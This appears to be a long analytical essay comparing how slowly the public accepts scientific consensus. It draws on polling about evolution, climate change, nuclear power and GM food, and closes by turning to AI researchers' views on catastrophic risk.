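| Group | Rejected evolution, two questions | Rejected evolution, one question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 31% | 18% | 13 points |
| White evangelical Protestants | 66% | 38% | 28 points |
| Black Protestants | 59% | 27% | 32 points |

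Among people with no religion, the wording made almost no difference. Scientific American's *How many creationists are there in America* gives 87% and 88% acceptance for the two versions.

A 2006 Pew experiment helps to explain the result. Pew asked half its respondents whether they believed in God before asking about evolution, expecting that believers would then feel freer to accept it. But 50% accepted evolution when the religious questions came first, compared with 51% without them. Believers in 2018 were evidently responding to the chance to include God in their answer about evolution itself.

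Gallup's question also offers guided evolution from the start, yet it yields about twice as many creationists as Pew's new one. Taken literally, it should yield fewer, since its creationist option adds that humans appeared within the last 10,000 years. The most likely reason is that Gallup's creationist option mentions God and Pew's does not, so a devout person who wants to affirm God's role can choose between two options in Gallup's poll but has only one in Pew's. A June 2026 poll by Research Co. (2026) offered no guided option, and 47% of Americans said that humans evolved while 39% said that God created them in their present form.

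### The length of the American lag

The start and end dates of the lag between scientific and public acceptance are both debatable. American naturalists had accepted common descent by the mid-1870s, but many still made an exception for humans, so a strict historian might start as late as 1900. Biologists agreed on natural selection only in the 1940s. The table uses 1875, 1900 and 1945 as starting dates.

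| Experts accepted | Public measure | Majority reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common descent, 1875 | Humans developed from earlier animals (Miller) | 2016 | 141 years |
| Common descent, 1875 | Either of Gallup's evolution options | 2004 | 129 years |
| Human evolution, 1900 | Humans developed from earlier animals (Miller) | 2016 | 116 years |
| Natural selection, 1945 | Humans developed from earlier animals (Miller) | 2016 | 71 years |
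| Natural selection, 1945 | Humans evolved and God had no part (Gallup) | Not by 2024 | At least 79 years |

The figure of 71 years is misleading because it compares the date when experts agreed on the cause of evolution with the date when the public accepted that evolution happened. The last row is a fairer comparison, but its standard is too strict, since a person can accept natural selection and still believe that God set it up. A different question gives a far shorter lag. In a 2005 survey that Miller, Scott and Okamoto cite, 78% of American adults agreed with a description of natural selection in plants and animals that left out the word "evolution". By that measure, most of the public had accepted natural selection within about sixty years of the biologists. But in the same survey, 62% said God had created humans whole, without evolution.

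The end date is also uncertain, partly because a small difference in wording can move it by decades. In 1985, 45% of Americans accepted Miller's statement, and opinion stayed near that level for more than twenty years. A statement that drew six points more agreement would have had majority support in 1985, cutting the lag from 141 years to 110 or fewer. Pew's change of wording moved its result by 13 points. Gallup's total first passed 50% in 2004 but fell below half again in 2006 and 2012.

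Representative opinion polls began only in the 1930s, decades after the *Origin*, and the two series here start half a century after that. Acceptance may have climbed slowly from almost nothing, or it may have risen early and then fallen, as it did among Mormon students in the mid-twentieth century. A lag of 110 to 140 years is a fair estimate for human evolution, but the true lag was shorter if most Americans accepted evolution at some point before 1982 and later stopped accepting it.

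### Changed minds or new generations

Acceptance among the most fundamentalist Americans rose from 8% in 1988 to 32% in 2019, and about 30% of adults count as fundamentalists by Miller's definition. The contribution to national acceptance is their share of the population multiplied by the rise:

0.30 × (32 − 8) = 7.2 percentage points

The 7 points attributed to fundamentalists are about half of the 14-point rise since 2005, but they cover a longer period. In 1988, 52% of men and 41% of women accepted evolution, or about 46% overall, so acceptance rose only about 8 points from then to 2019. If fundamentalists account for nearly all of that rise, acceptance among everyone else must have stayed at about 63%. But acceptance among the least fundamentalist rose from 78% to 91%. Either people in the middle of the fundamentalism scale became less accepting, or the highest scorers are a smaller group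 than the 30% used in the estimate. The second explanation seems likelier, and it would make the 7-point estimate too high.

Even if the 24-point rise is correct, it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. The fundamentalists of 2019 were mostly different people from those of 1988, many of whom had died. Some of the rise must come from younger fundamentalists who never rejected evolution.

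The effect of cohort replacement, in which young adults take the place of older people who die, can be roughly estimated. In 2019, 68% of Americans aged 18 to 24 accepted evolution, compared with 45% of those aged 55 and over. If young adults replace about 1.5% of the adult population each year, and people keep their opinions as they age, this 23-point gap raises acceptance by 0.015 × 23, or about a third of a point a year. Over ten years, that adds up to about 3.5 points, a quarter of the increase that the University of Michigan (2021) reports for the decade to 2019. Over the thirty-one years from 1988 to 2019, it adds up to nearly 11 points, which is more than the whole rise in that period, so either the gap between young and old used to be smaller or some people became less accepting as they aged.

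Polls differ on how much creationist belief varies with age. In Research Co.'s 2026 poll, 18% of people aged 18 to 34 said God had definitely created humans in their present form, compared with 47% of those aged 55 and over. In Gallup's 2024 poll, the creationist share was almost the same at every age, at 35% for the youngest group and 38% for the oldest. Gallup interviewed only 175 people under 35, so its figure for them could easily be wrong by seven or eight points. But if Gallup's figures are right, creationism will decline little as younger generations replace older ones.

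Rising education probably contributed less. The share of Americans with a college degree almost doubled between 1988 and 2018, say from 20% to 35%. In Pew's 2014 survey, 73% of graduates accepted evolution, compared with roughly 57% of other adults. The extra graduates would add 0.15 × 16, or 2.4 points, to overall acceptance, even if college caused the whole gap.

These estimates overlap and cannot be added up, because a young fundamentalist with a degree belongs in all three. The answer also depends on how researchers divide the population. *Evolution Denial Survey* reports that acceptance had hardly changed in 35 years, either among scientifically literate adults or among the rest. With that division, almost the whole rise in acceptance comes from more people becoming scientifically literate.

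*The Acceptance of Evolution* (Miller, Laspra and colleagues, 2024) tracked how individuals changed their minds by following about 5,000 members of Generation X for 33 years, starting when they were at school. As students, a third had no opinion on Miller's statement and another 44% thought it only probably true or probably false, according to the University of Michigan's *Study shows the evolving attitudes of Gen X toward evolution*. In the fifteen years after high school, 28% decided that it was definitely true and 27% that it was definitely false. The share who were certain had more than doubled, but the two groups would have almost cancelled out in a national average. The long stalemate before 2010 may therefore hide a good deal of individual change, most of it in early adulthood.

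Acceptance of evolution began rising faster after about 2009, too fast to be explained by younger generations replacing older ones. Even in the General Social Survey, which gives stricter evidence, acceptance rose about 10 points from its 2005 level in roughly a decade, and generational replacement would account for only a third of that. Once public opinion on evolution began to change, it could change quickly, mainly because so many people had never held a firm view.

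### Britain, Japan, Turkey and the United States

Miller, Scott and Okamoto compared the United States with Japan and 32 European countries. At least 80% of adults in Iceland, Denmark, Sweden and France accepted human evolution, as did 78% in Japan. The United States came second to last at 40%, ahead of only Turkey, at about a quarter. The Dish's *Creationism Lives* (2010) quotes later figures of 69% for China, 64% for South Korea and 45% for the United States.

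Britain ranked near the top, but The Panda's Thumb's *Well, at least we beat Turkey* (2006) notes that a BBC poll that spring found fewer than half of Britons choosing evolution. As in America, the wording probably explains much of the difference between the polls. Firm rejection is a steadier measure, and only 7% of people in Great Britain said human evolution was absolutely false, compared with a third of Americans.

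Newer polls make the United States look less exceptional. *Reconciling evolution*, a study of a college course on biology and theology, cites Pew surveys in which 29% of Greeks, 26% of Russians and 23% of Poles said that humans had always existed in their present form. So did 31% of Americans when Pew asked them in two steps. The Russian figure is surprising because an officially atheist state ran the country's schools for seventy years. Canadians are still clearly more likely than Americans to accept evolution. In June 2026, 62% of Canadians and 47% of Americans said humans had evolved, according to NCSE's *A new poll of Canadians and Americans on evolution and creationism*.

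Lack of knowledge does not explain why Americans accept evolution less readily than Europeans. Miller, Scott and Okamoto found that Americans scored slightly higher on a test of genetics than people in nine European countries. Knowing more genetics was linked to accepting evolution about as strongly in the United States as in Europe. The deficit model would therefore predict that Americans accept evolution at least as readily as Europeans.

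The links between acceptance of evolution and religion and politics differed much more between the United States and Europe. The researchers measured each link with a path coefficient, which here runs from −1 to 1 and is further from zero when the link is stronger. The coefficient between fundamentalist belief and acceptance of evolution was −0.42 in the United States and −0.24 in the nine European countries. For opposition to abortion, it was −0.31 in the United States and −0.09 in Europe. Since nothing in biology connects abortion with common descent, the link suggests that the two issues had become parts of one political outlook in America. In the 1990s, the Republican parties of seven states had adopted platforms demanding that creation science be taught. No major party in Europe or Japan campaigned against evolution.

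Coyne thinks this account understates the role of religion in general. Across the 34 countries, he found that the more religious a country is, the less its people accept evolution, even when the United States is excluded. Turkey has few Protestants of any kind, and 34% of American Catholics chose Gallup's creationist option in 2019 even though their church permits belief in evolution. His evidence shows that Protestant fundamentalism can't be the whole cause. But religious countries also tend to be poorer and have fewer graduates, so comparing national averages can't isolate the effect of religion. *Acceptance of evolution by high school students* cites a study of Greek biology students in which religiosity and acceptance were only weakly related, and suggests that religion's influence depends on the society.

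This variation between countries weakens any argument that the public takes a century to accept a startling scientific claim. If the idea that humans descend from animals were simply too hard or too humiliating to accept quickly, Japan and Denmark should have resisted it too.

### Knowing the theory and rejecting it

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, argued that people's answers about evolution are a good measure of their cultural identity, in this case religiosity, but a poor measure of their scientific literacy.

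Kahan explains the rejection of evolution as identity-protective reasoning. A person's opinion of human ancestry hardly affects their daily life, but it can affect how their family and congregation regard them. They therefore have more reason to protect their standing than to judge the evidence correctly. Intelligence does not prevent this, since a clever person is also better at finding faults in unwelcome evidence. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Weekend update*, Kahan discusses the "knowing disbeliever", such as a bright student who understands evolution better than most people who believe in it but still rejects it.

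The main evidence comes from rewording a single question. According to NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*, the 2012 General Social Survey asked half its respondents whether Miller's statement was true or false. The other half saw the same statement with "according to the theory of evolution" added at the start. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Constructing an "Ordinary climate science intelligence" assessment* reports that religious people were less likely than others to give the scientifically correct answer to the original version, but that this difference disappeared with the added words. Religious respondents knew what the theory claimed, and the new wording let them report it without endorsing it.

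The National Science Board, which publishes *Science and Engineering Indicators*, had already acted on a similar worry. In 2010 it cut the evolution question from the report, saying the answers "conflated knowledge" with belief, according to Physics Today's *A fresh look required for S&T indicators survey* (2010). It has left the question out of its measure of scientific literacy ever since. *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*, a study of religious and non-religious people, raises the same problem with tests of evolution, since a test that counts disbelief as ignorance will make religious people look less informed than they are.

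Correct answers to the reworded question are weak evidence of understanding, however. The added words almost give away the answer, because anyone who has heard that evolution means people came from apes can get it right. The experiment shows that religious Americans know which answer the theory supports, but not that they have understood the evidence and rejected it anyway.

Another objection is that sincere belief could explain much of what Kahan attributes to group loyalty. A person who is convinced that Genesis is a literal record has a reason to reject human evolution even in private. Pew's experiment offers a rough way to separate the two explanations. Among white evangelicals, 66% rejected evolution when they had to answer before mentioning God, and 38% did when they could give God a role at once. The 28-point difference fits Kahan's account, since only the social meaning of the answer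 had changed, not the evidence about evolution. The remaining 38% look more like people who sincerely think humans have always existed in their present form. Another Pew test, from 2013, is also consistent with both explanations. In it, 41% of white evangelicals said that "animals and other living things" had evolved, but only 27% said so of "humans and other living things". The doctrine concerns human origins, so sincere literalists and loyal group members would both be expected to resist evolution most on that question.

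Identity is also less fixed than the theory may suggest. Fundamentalists' acceptance of evolution quadrupled in thirty years, and changes in state science standards affected what students believed as adults. People can learn from evidence and teaching, particularly if they don't have to choose between science and their church.

### The division between the parties

Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats accepted evolution in 2009. By 2013 the figures were 43% and 67%, so the gap had grown from 10 points to 24. In 2019, 34% of conservative Republicans and 83% of liberal Democrats accepted human evolution. That gap of 49 points is larger than the gap between the parties as a whole because it compares the two ends of the political range.

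Kahan thought Pew's questions might have exaggerated the contrast between the parties, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Did Pew stumble in its annual poll on support for evolution* (2014). Gallup's 2024 poll gives him some support. In each party, 32% said that God had guided evolution. The parties differed on the other two options. Creation was chosen by 55% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats, while 8% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats said that God had no part in evolution. A question that doesn't separate guided from unguided evolution would not show that most Democrats also gave God a role.

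It is unclear how much of the division is due to politics itself. *Evolution Denial Survey* attributes all of it to religion, because fundamentalists are mostly Republicans. Religion may explain the division in a single survey, but it does not easily explain why acceptance of evolution fell 11 points among Republicans in four years, when fundamentalism was not growing. Some Republicans may have changed their answers to match their party, or people who accepted evolution may have left the party.

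The party division over evolution came late. William Jennings Bryan, the leading campaigner against evolution in the 1920s, was a Democrat. The early politics of a scientific claim can therefore be a poor guide to its later politics, and this may be true of AI risk too.

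## Climate change, nuclear power and genetically modified food

Americans' slow acceptance of evolution may be typical of how the public treats scientific claims, or it may be a special case. *Public and Scientists’ Views on Science and Society* (Funk and Rainie, 2015) reports the most direct test, a pair of surveys that asked scientists and the public the same questions about 13 issues, including evolution. Pew Research Center surveyed 2,002 American adults in August 2014 and, over the following weeks, 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's largest general scientific society. The two groups differed by ten percentage points or more on 11 issues. In some cases, such as evolution, the public doubted what most scientists believed, while in others it feared something most scientists considered safe.

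### Doubt and fear in the Pew surveys

The table shows eight of the issues. Genetically modified (GM) food comes mainly from crops whose genes scientists have altered directly in a laboratory.

| Statement or policy | Scientists who agree | Public who agree | Gap in points | How the public differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 | More afraid |
| Food grown with pesticides is generally safe to eat | 68% | 28% | 40 | More afraid |
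| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87% | 50% | 37 | More doubtful |
| Humans have evolved over time | 98% | 65% | 33 | More doubtful |
| Population growth will be a major problem | 82% | 59% | 23 | More doubtful |
| The US should build more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% | 20 | More afraid |
| Parents should have to vaccinate their children | 86% | 68% | 18 | Some of each |
| The US should allow more offshore oil drilling | 32% | 52% | −20 | Less afraid |

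The gap is positive for both GM food and climate change because Pew's statements happened to match what most scientists think, so its sign doesn't show whether the public is more or less worried than scientists. If the first statement had been that GM food is *unsafe*, 57% of the public and at most 12% of scientists would have agreed, a gap of minus 45 points or lower. The public was slow to accept both scientists' reassurance about GM food and their warning about climate change. Evolution involves neither reassurance nor warning, because it isn't a claim about danger.

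AAAS members work in every branch of science, so few of them specialise in any one of these subjects. Being a specialist made little difference on climate change, which 89% of the earth scientists and 87% of all members attributed to human activity. The nuclear question is harder to interpret because it was about policy. A third of AAAS members opposed building more reactors, but a scientist may think reactors are safe and still oppose them as too expensive.

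### Belief in human-caused climate change

The consensus on climate change is recent enough to date fairly well. In its first report, in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left open whether human activity had begun to warm the planet. In its second, in 1995, the panel concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. A stricter standard might date the consensus to 2001, when the panel judged that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming. Several independent studies have since found between 90% and 100% agreement among climate scientists, according to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026).

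In the early 2000s, majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of rising temperatures, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high*. If experts agreed in 1995, the American public took less than ten years to follow, compared with well over a century for human evolution.

But the agreement between the parties did not last. Branch (2026) reports in *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* that in March 2026, 90% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans blamed human activity for climate change. A large part of the public accepted the scientific view early and later rejected it.

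Three national surveys in spring 2026 asked what is causing the warming.

| Survey | Human activity | Natural causes | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 64% | 34% | 3% no opinion |
| Yale and George Mason, April | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| Pew, March | 48% | 22% | 12% no solid evidence of warming, 17% not sure |

Question wording explains much of the difference, as it did with evolution. Gallup asked people to choose between two causes. Pew also let them answer that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure, and 29% chose one of those answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) shows that the share blaming human activity has stayed between 45% and 53% since 2016. By Pew's measure, then, the gap between scientists and the public is about as wide as it was in 2014.

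Belief in climate change has also fallen at times. In 2006 and early 2007, 77% of Americans told Pew there was solid evidence of warming. That share fell to about six in ten in 2009 and 2010, then recovered to 72% by 2014.

Among Democrats, 90% of those with a postgraduate degree blame human activity for climate change, compared with 63% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Among Republicans, the share is about one in five at every level of education, and the most educated are the most likely to blame natural patterns. The deficit model therefore fits Democrats much better than Republicans. Age matters only among Republicans. About 40% of those under 30 blame human activity, compared with 8% of those 65 and over. If young Republicans keep this opinion as they get older, cohort replacement will slowly narrow the gap.

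People in other countries are less likely than Americans to doubt that the world is warming. In April 2026, 68% of Americans said global warming was happening. In India the figure was 84%, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the Indian Mind, Winter 2025/2026*, though that survey first gave people a short definition of global warming, which may have raised the number who agreed. The economist Peter Andre and his colleagues reported in 2024 that 89% of people across 125 countries wanted their governments to do more about climate change.

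Worry about climate change and action on it vary separately from belief in it. Two-thirds of Americans say they are at least somewhat worried about global warming, but 69% rarely or never discuss it with family and friends. In 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government should do more about it, and the parties have been at least 51 points apart throughout the decade Pew has asked the question, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

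### The industry campaign

Companies that sold or depended on fossil fuels began to resist the scientists' conclusions before the consensus had fully formed. In 1989 oil and coal companies, carmakers and electric utilities set up the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions and argued that the science was too uncertain to justify them. In 1995 the coalition's own technical advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established, in a document that later came out in a lawsuit. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had been forecasting global warming accurately since the late 1970s. For many years, though, the company's public statements emphasized the uncertainties.

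The campaigners could succeed by making people think scientists disagreed, without convincing anyone that the planet was not warming. In 1998 a group working with the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, drafted a plan that defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. Four years later Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, warned his party that voters would change their minds if they believed the science was settled, and advised it to keep stressing the lack of certainty.

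Many Americans did come to think that scientists disagreed. In 2010 only 44% told Pew that scientists generally agreed that human activity was warming the Earth, rising to 57% by 2014. Experiments also show how such a campaign could work. In 2017 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues found that reading about a petition on which some 31,000 Americans with science degrees rejected human-caused warming lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement. When people also read an accurate statement of the consensus, the two effects largely cancelled out.

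The campaign's effect on public doubt is harder to show outside the laboratory. People underestimate scientific agreement even on subjects that no industry has tried to mislead them about. In 2014, 52% of Americans thought scientists were divided over whether the universe began with the Big Bang. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports that the lowest estimates of the climate consensus came from participants in China, where American oil companies had little reason to campaign. Some of the doubt in America would probably have existed without the campaign.

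Republicans' change of mind is better evidence that the campaign had an effect, because they had already accepted the scientific view. But they may instead have been following their party's leaders, as many voters do, since Republican politicians were turning against climate regulation in the same years. The campaigners were also trying to influence those leaders, so the two explanations overlap, and polls cannot separate them.

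### The gateway belief model

Luntz's warning resembles a psychological theory called the gateway belief model, which van der Linden and three colleagues set out in 2015. It describes a chain of four steps:

1. A message tells people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change.
2. People raise their estimate of how many scientists agree, which is their perceived consensus.
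3. The higher estimate makes them surer that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it.
4. These beliefs and worries increase their support for public action.

Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the later changes depend on it.

Telling people how many scientists agree changes their estimates of that agreement. In an American experiment, *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, people's average estimate was 67%, and it rose by 23 points after they read the true figure. This also works for GM food. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people who read that 97% of food scientists consider GM food safe raised their average estimate from 57% to 87%. Another group read that only 63% agreed, and their average stayed at 64%. Such a message is therefore of little use when experts really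 are divided.

The later steps are much weaker. In the 27-country test, 10,527 people were assigned to read either the standard 97% message, a longer version adding that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider the situation a crisis, or an unrelated text. The table shows the standard message's effect on each outcome in units of Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between the average for people who read the message and the average for those who read the unrelated text, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ.

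| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

An effect of 0.47 means the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of those who did not. On support for public action, the figure is 51%, barely above the 50% that would mean no effect. The longer message worked no better.

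This result does not refute the model, because effects shrink at each step of a chain. The message moved perceived consensus by 0.47 and belief in human causation by 0.10, so about a fifth of the effect carried over (0.10 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 0.21). If a fifth carried over again from belief to policy support, the final effect would be:

0.10 × 0.21 ≈ 0.02

The researchers measured an effect that small, but they would have needed about 39,000 people in each group to detect it reliably, and they had about 3,500. They also acknowledge that they did not test the chain itself. But if the model is right and a single message has this small an effect on policy, it has little practical value for anyone who wants to change policy.

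The sample may have made the message look less effective than it is. The researchers recruited people through social media, and 68% had university degrees. On average, participants already estimated the consensus at 85%, so the message had little to correct. Yet earlier experiments, most of them American, gave similar results. One review that pooled them found an effect of 0.56 on perceived consensus and only about 0.1 on beliefs and worry. Another review found that messages about climate change did not alter support for public action.

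Dan Kahan, who explains the rejection of evolution as loyalty to a group, has criticised the model since its early days. In 2017 he reanalysed the data behind the original paper and found that people who had read the message hardly differed from those who had not in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The original claim rested on correlations between the model's steps, which can mislead because people's own opinions may shape what they think scientists believe. In *The (im-)moral scientist*, participants who agreed with a statement about climate change, GM food or evolution were also more likely to think that scientists agreed with it.

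In the 27-country test, however, right-leaning participants changed their estimates slightly more than others did, mainly because they had started with lower ones. This counts against Kahan's explanation, which implies that they would have ignored the message to protect their standing in a group.

Believing that scientists agree about evolution may do little to persuade people who reject it for other reasons. In 2014, 47% of the Americans who rejected human evolution already believed that scientists generally agreed about it, so a message about the consensus would have given them no new information.

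### Dread and nuclear power

The public feared nuclear power much more than experts did, even before the first famous accident. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked small groups in Oregon to rank 30 hazards, including handguns, smoking and swimming. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth.

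The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. The other groups guessed that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than any other hazard on the list, but they judged its risk by what could happen in a very bad year.

Slovic's team also asked people to rate the qualities of each hazard. People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, seeing its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, delayed, poorly understood, catastrophic and fatal. They saw X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as more voluntary and familiar. Slovic reduced these qualities to two dimensions. *Dread* covers hazards that people can't control and that might kill many at once, and *unfamiliarity* covers those that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Average ratings of dread and deadliness predicted average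 judgements of risk almost perfectly.

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, objected that averages make this relationship look stronger than it is. The same qualities explain much less well why one person fears nuclear power and another does not. The explanation is also partly circular, since dreading a hazard is much the same as fearing it.

Still, Slovic's work shows that the public was not simply ignorant of the facts. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, while another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both cause 100 deaths a year on average, but in most years the second kills nobody. A person can know all this and reasonably fear the second more. Fear of an AI catastrophe is similar, since the chance of one matters far more than the number of people AI has killed so far.

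Trust and personal benefit also affect fear. *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) reports that most radiation experts consider nuclear power and nuclear waste less dangerous than the public does, but see more danger in medical X-rays and in radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Patients benefit from X-rays and tend to trust doctors, whereas many people distrusted the managers of nuclear plants.

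Accidents can turn such distrust into lasting opposition. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue that hazards experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm because news coverage, campaigners and official responses can amplify an event until its social and economic effects far exceed the physical damage. The standard example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which caused no known deaths but led to stricter and more expensive regulation of the whole American nuclear industry.

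American polls since the 1990s suggest a smaller role for accidents. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that supporters of nuclear energy outnumbered opponents from 2004 to 2015, including after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. A majority opposed it only in 2016, when natural gas was cheap. By 2025 support had recovered to 61%, one point below its record. Gallup suggests that energy prices influenced these changes. But its figures begin in 1994, so they can't show whether opinion changed after Three Mile Island or the much deadlier Chernobyl accident of 1986.

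Support for building more nuclear reactors rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, with gains in both parties, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). If scientists' opinion has not changed since 2014, the gap between scientists and the public has shrunk from 20 points to 6. When asked for their main reason, 40% of supporters said nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, and only 13% said it was safe. Safety was still the most common reason for opposing it. Many people therefore seem to have decided that the benefits outweigh the danger, not that there is no danger. Fear has probably declined somewhat too. *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a survey by the environmental group ecoAmerica, finds that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018.

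People remain less willing to live near a reactor. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reported that 53% opposed building a nuclear plant in their area, including 67% of women and 38% of men. In 2001, 63% opposed one (Gallup, 2026, full results).

### Confidence and knowledge about GM food

GM food shares several qualities that made nuclear power frightening. People can't see or taste the modification, and they may eat it without knowing. Early GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies, and shoppers noticed little benefit. In Britain, the government had assured the public for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. Imports of GM soya reached Europe later that year, when people had little trust in official promises about food.

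In Pew's 2014 survey, 67% of Americans also said that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. College graduates were closer to scientists' view, but still split almost evenly, with 49% calling GM food safe and 47% unsafe. More men than women called it safe (47% versus 28%).

Later polling shows little sign that the public adopted the scientists' view. When Pew surveyed 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% called GM food unsafe and 13% called it safe. This time people could also say they did not know enough to answer, and over a third did.

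The best-known study of this fear is *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least*, published in January 2019. The researchers asked a representative sample of American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. People who opposed GM food more strongly tended to score lower on the test but rate their own understanding higher. Surveys in France and Germany showed the same pattern. If this is right, giving the strongest opponents more information may achieve little, because they think they already understand the subject.

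The finding applies less widely than its title suggests. It concerns the most extreme opponents of GM food. WashU's *Foes of genetically modified foods know less than they think, study finds* (2019) reports that more than 90% of participants opposed GM food to some degree. Cosmos reports that the pattern was weaker for gene therapy, a medical use of similar technology, and not statistically significant for climate change.

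Overconfidence may not be limited to opponents either. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of just over 2,000 British adults. Strong supporters and strong opponents of genetic science both believed they understood it well, but only the supporters scored well on the test. Very few people held the most negative views. For example, only 47 strongly agreed that those in charge of new developments in genetics could not be trusted to act in society's interests.

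*Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* even found the opposite relationship between confidence and opposition. People who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that GM food is safe. The effect of actual knowledge differed by subject. People who actually knew more about GM food were more accepting of it, but those who knew more about global warming were *less* likely to accept that humans cause it. A genetics test also can't settle every objection to GM food, because some people object to the pesticides farmers use with it or to the power of seed companies.

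### When the public fears more than scientists do

Commercial interest alone does not explain why the public feared some of these hazards and doubted others. Oil companies profited if people doubted climate change, just as seed companies and reactor builders profited if people thought their products were safe, and all of them offered reassurance. Yet much of the public came to share the oil companies' doubts while rejecting the seed companies' assurances.

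The sacrifices that came with believing in the danger varied more. A shopper who thinks GM food is harmful can buy something else, and half of Americans told Pew that they always or sometimes checked whether food was genetically modified. Someone who accepts that fossil fuels are warming the planet may have to accept more expensive petrol, heating and flights. Opposing nuclear power used to require little sacrifice from most Americans, because other fuels supplied over 80% of their electricity. If Gallup is right about prices, their opposition softened when energy became expensive.

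People also fear a hazard more when they would bear the harm and someone else would profit, as would happen if GM food made them ill. Climate change is closer to the reverse, because a driver benefits from petrol today and much of the harm falls on other people. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 68% of Americans expected global warming to harm future generations, and 45% expected it to harm them personally.

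Nuclear power, X-rays and radon are a useful check on this explanation, because the physical hazard from radiation is similar in each case. People fear nuclear power more than experts do. They fear X-rays less than experts do, because X-rays help the patient. The same is true of radon, although it has no benefits. But no company profits from radon, and a homeowner who takes it seriously has to pay to remove it.

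Vaccination fits less well. It protects the child who receives it and costs parents little, yet the public was less willing than scientists to make it compulsory. *Study reveals wide gaps in opinion between scientists and general public* (Santhanam, 2015) reports that Pew's own staff looked for a pattern that would explain the gaps and could not find one. Borenstein (2015) adds that the gaps did not follow a left-right divide. With only 13 issues and several features to choose from, it is easy to find an explanation that fits by chance.

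Evolution is unusual among the claims that the public doubted because no large industry profited from denying it and accepting it didn't raise electricity prices. Accepting it was hard for religious and social reasons, which may be why it became easier when churches and pollsters allowed people to keep a role for God. Warnings about AI resemble those about both climate change and nuclear power. As with climate change, powerful companies profit from the activity that experts warn about. But the feared catastrophe would be involuntary, unfamiliar and deadly, the qualities that made people dread nuclear reactors. Until recently, most people could also oppose AI without giving up anything they used.

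## What AI researchers believe about catastrophic risk

Most AI researchers seem to agree that the risk of an AI catastrophe deserves serious study. Most do not think a catastrophe is likely, and in a large survey from mid-2024 only 3% named it their greatest worry about AI. During 2026 many researchers at the leading companies became more openly alarmed, but it is unclear how much more alarmed the rest of the field has become.

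Public debate often treats three claims as one: that the risk is real enough to study, that a catastrophe is likely, and that preventing one should take priority over reducing AI's other harms. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks it unlikely, but may still make preventing it the top priority because everyone would die.

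### Whether the risk deserves study

In October 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, reports broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. More than half of the respondents also saw reason for "substantial" or "extreme" concern about risks other than extinction, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality.

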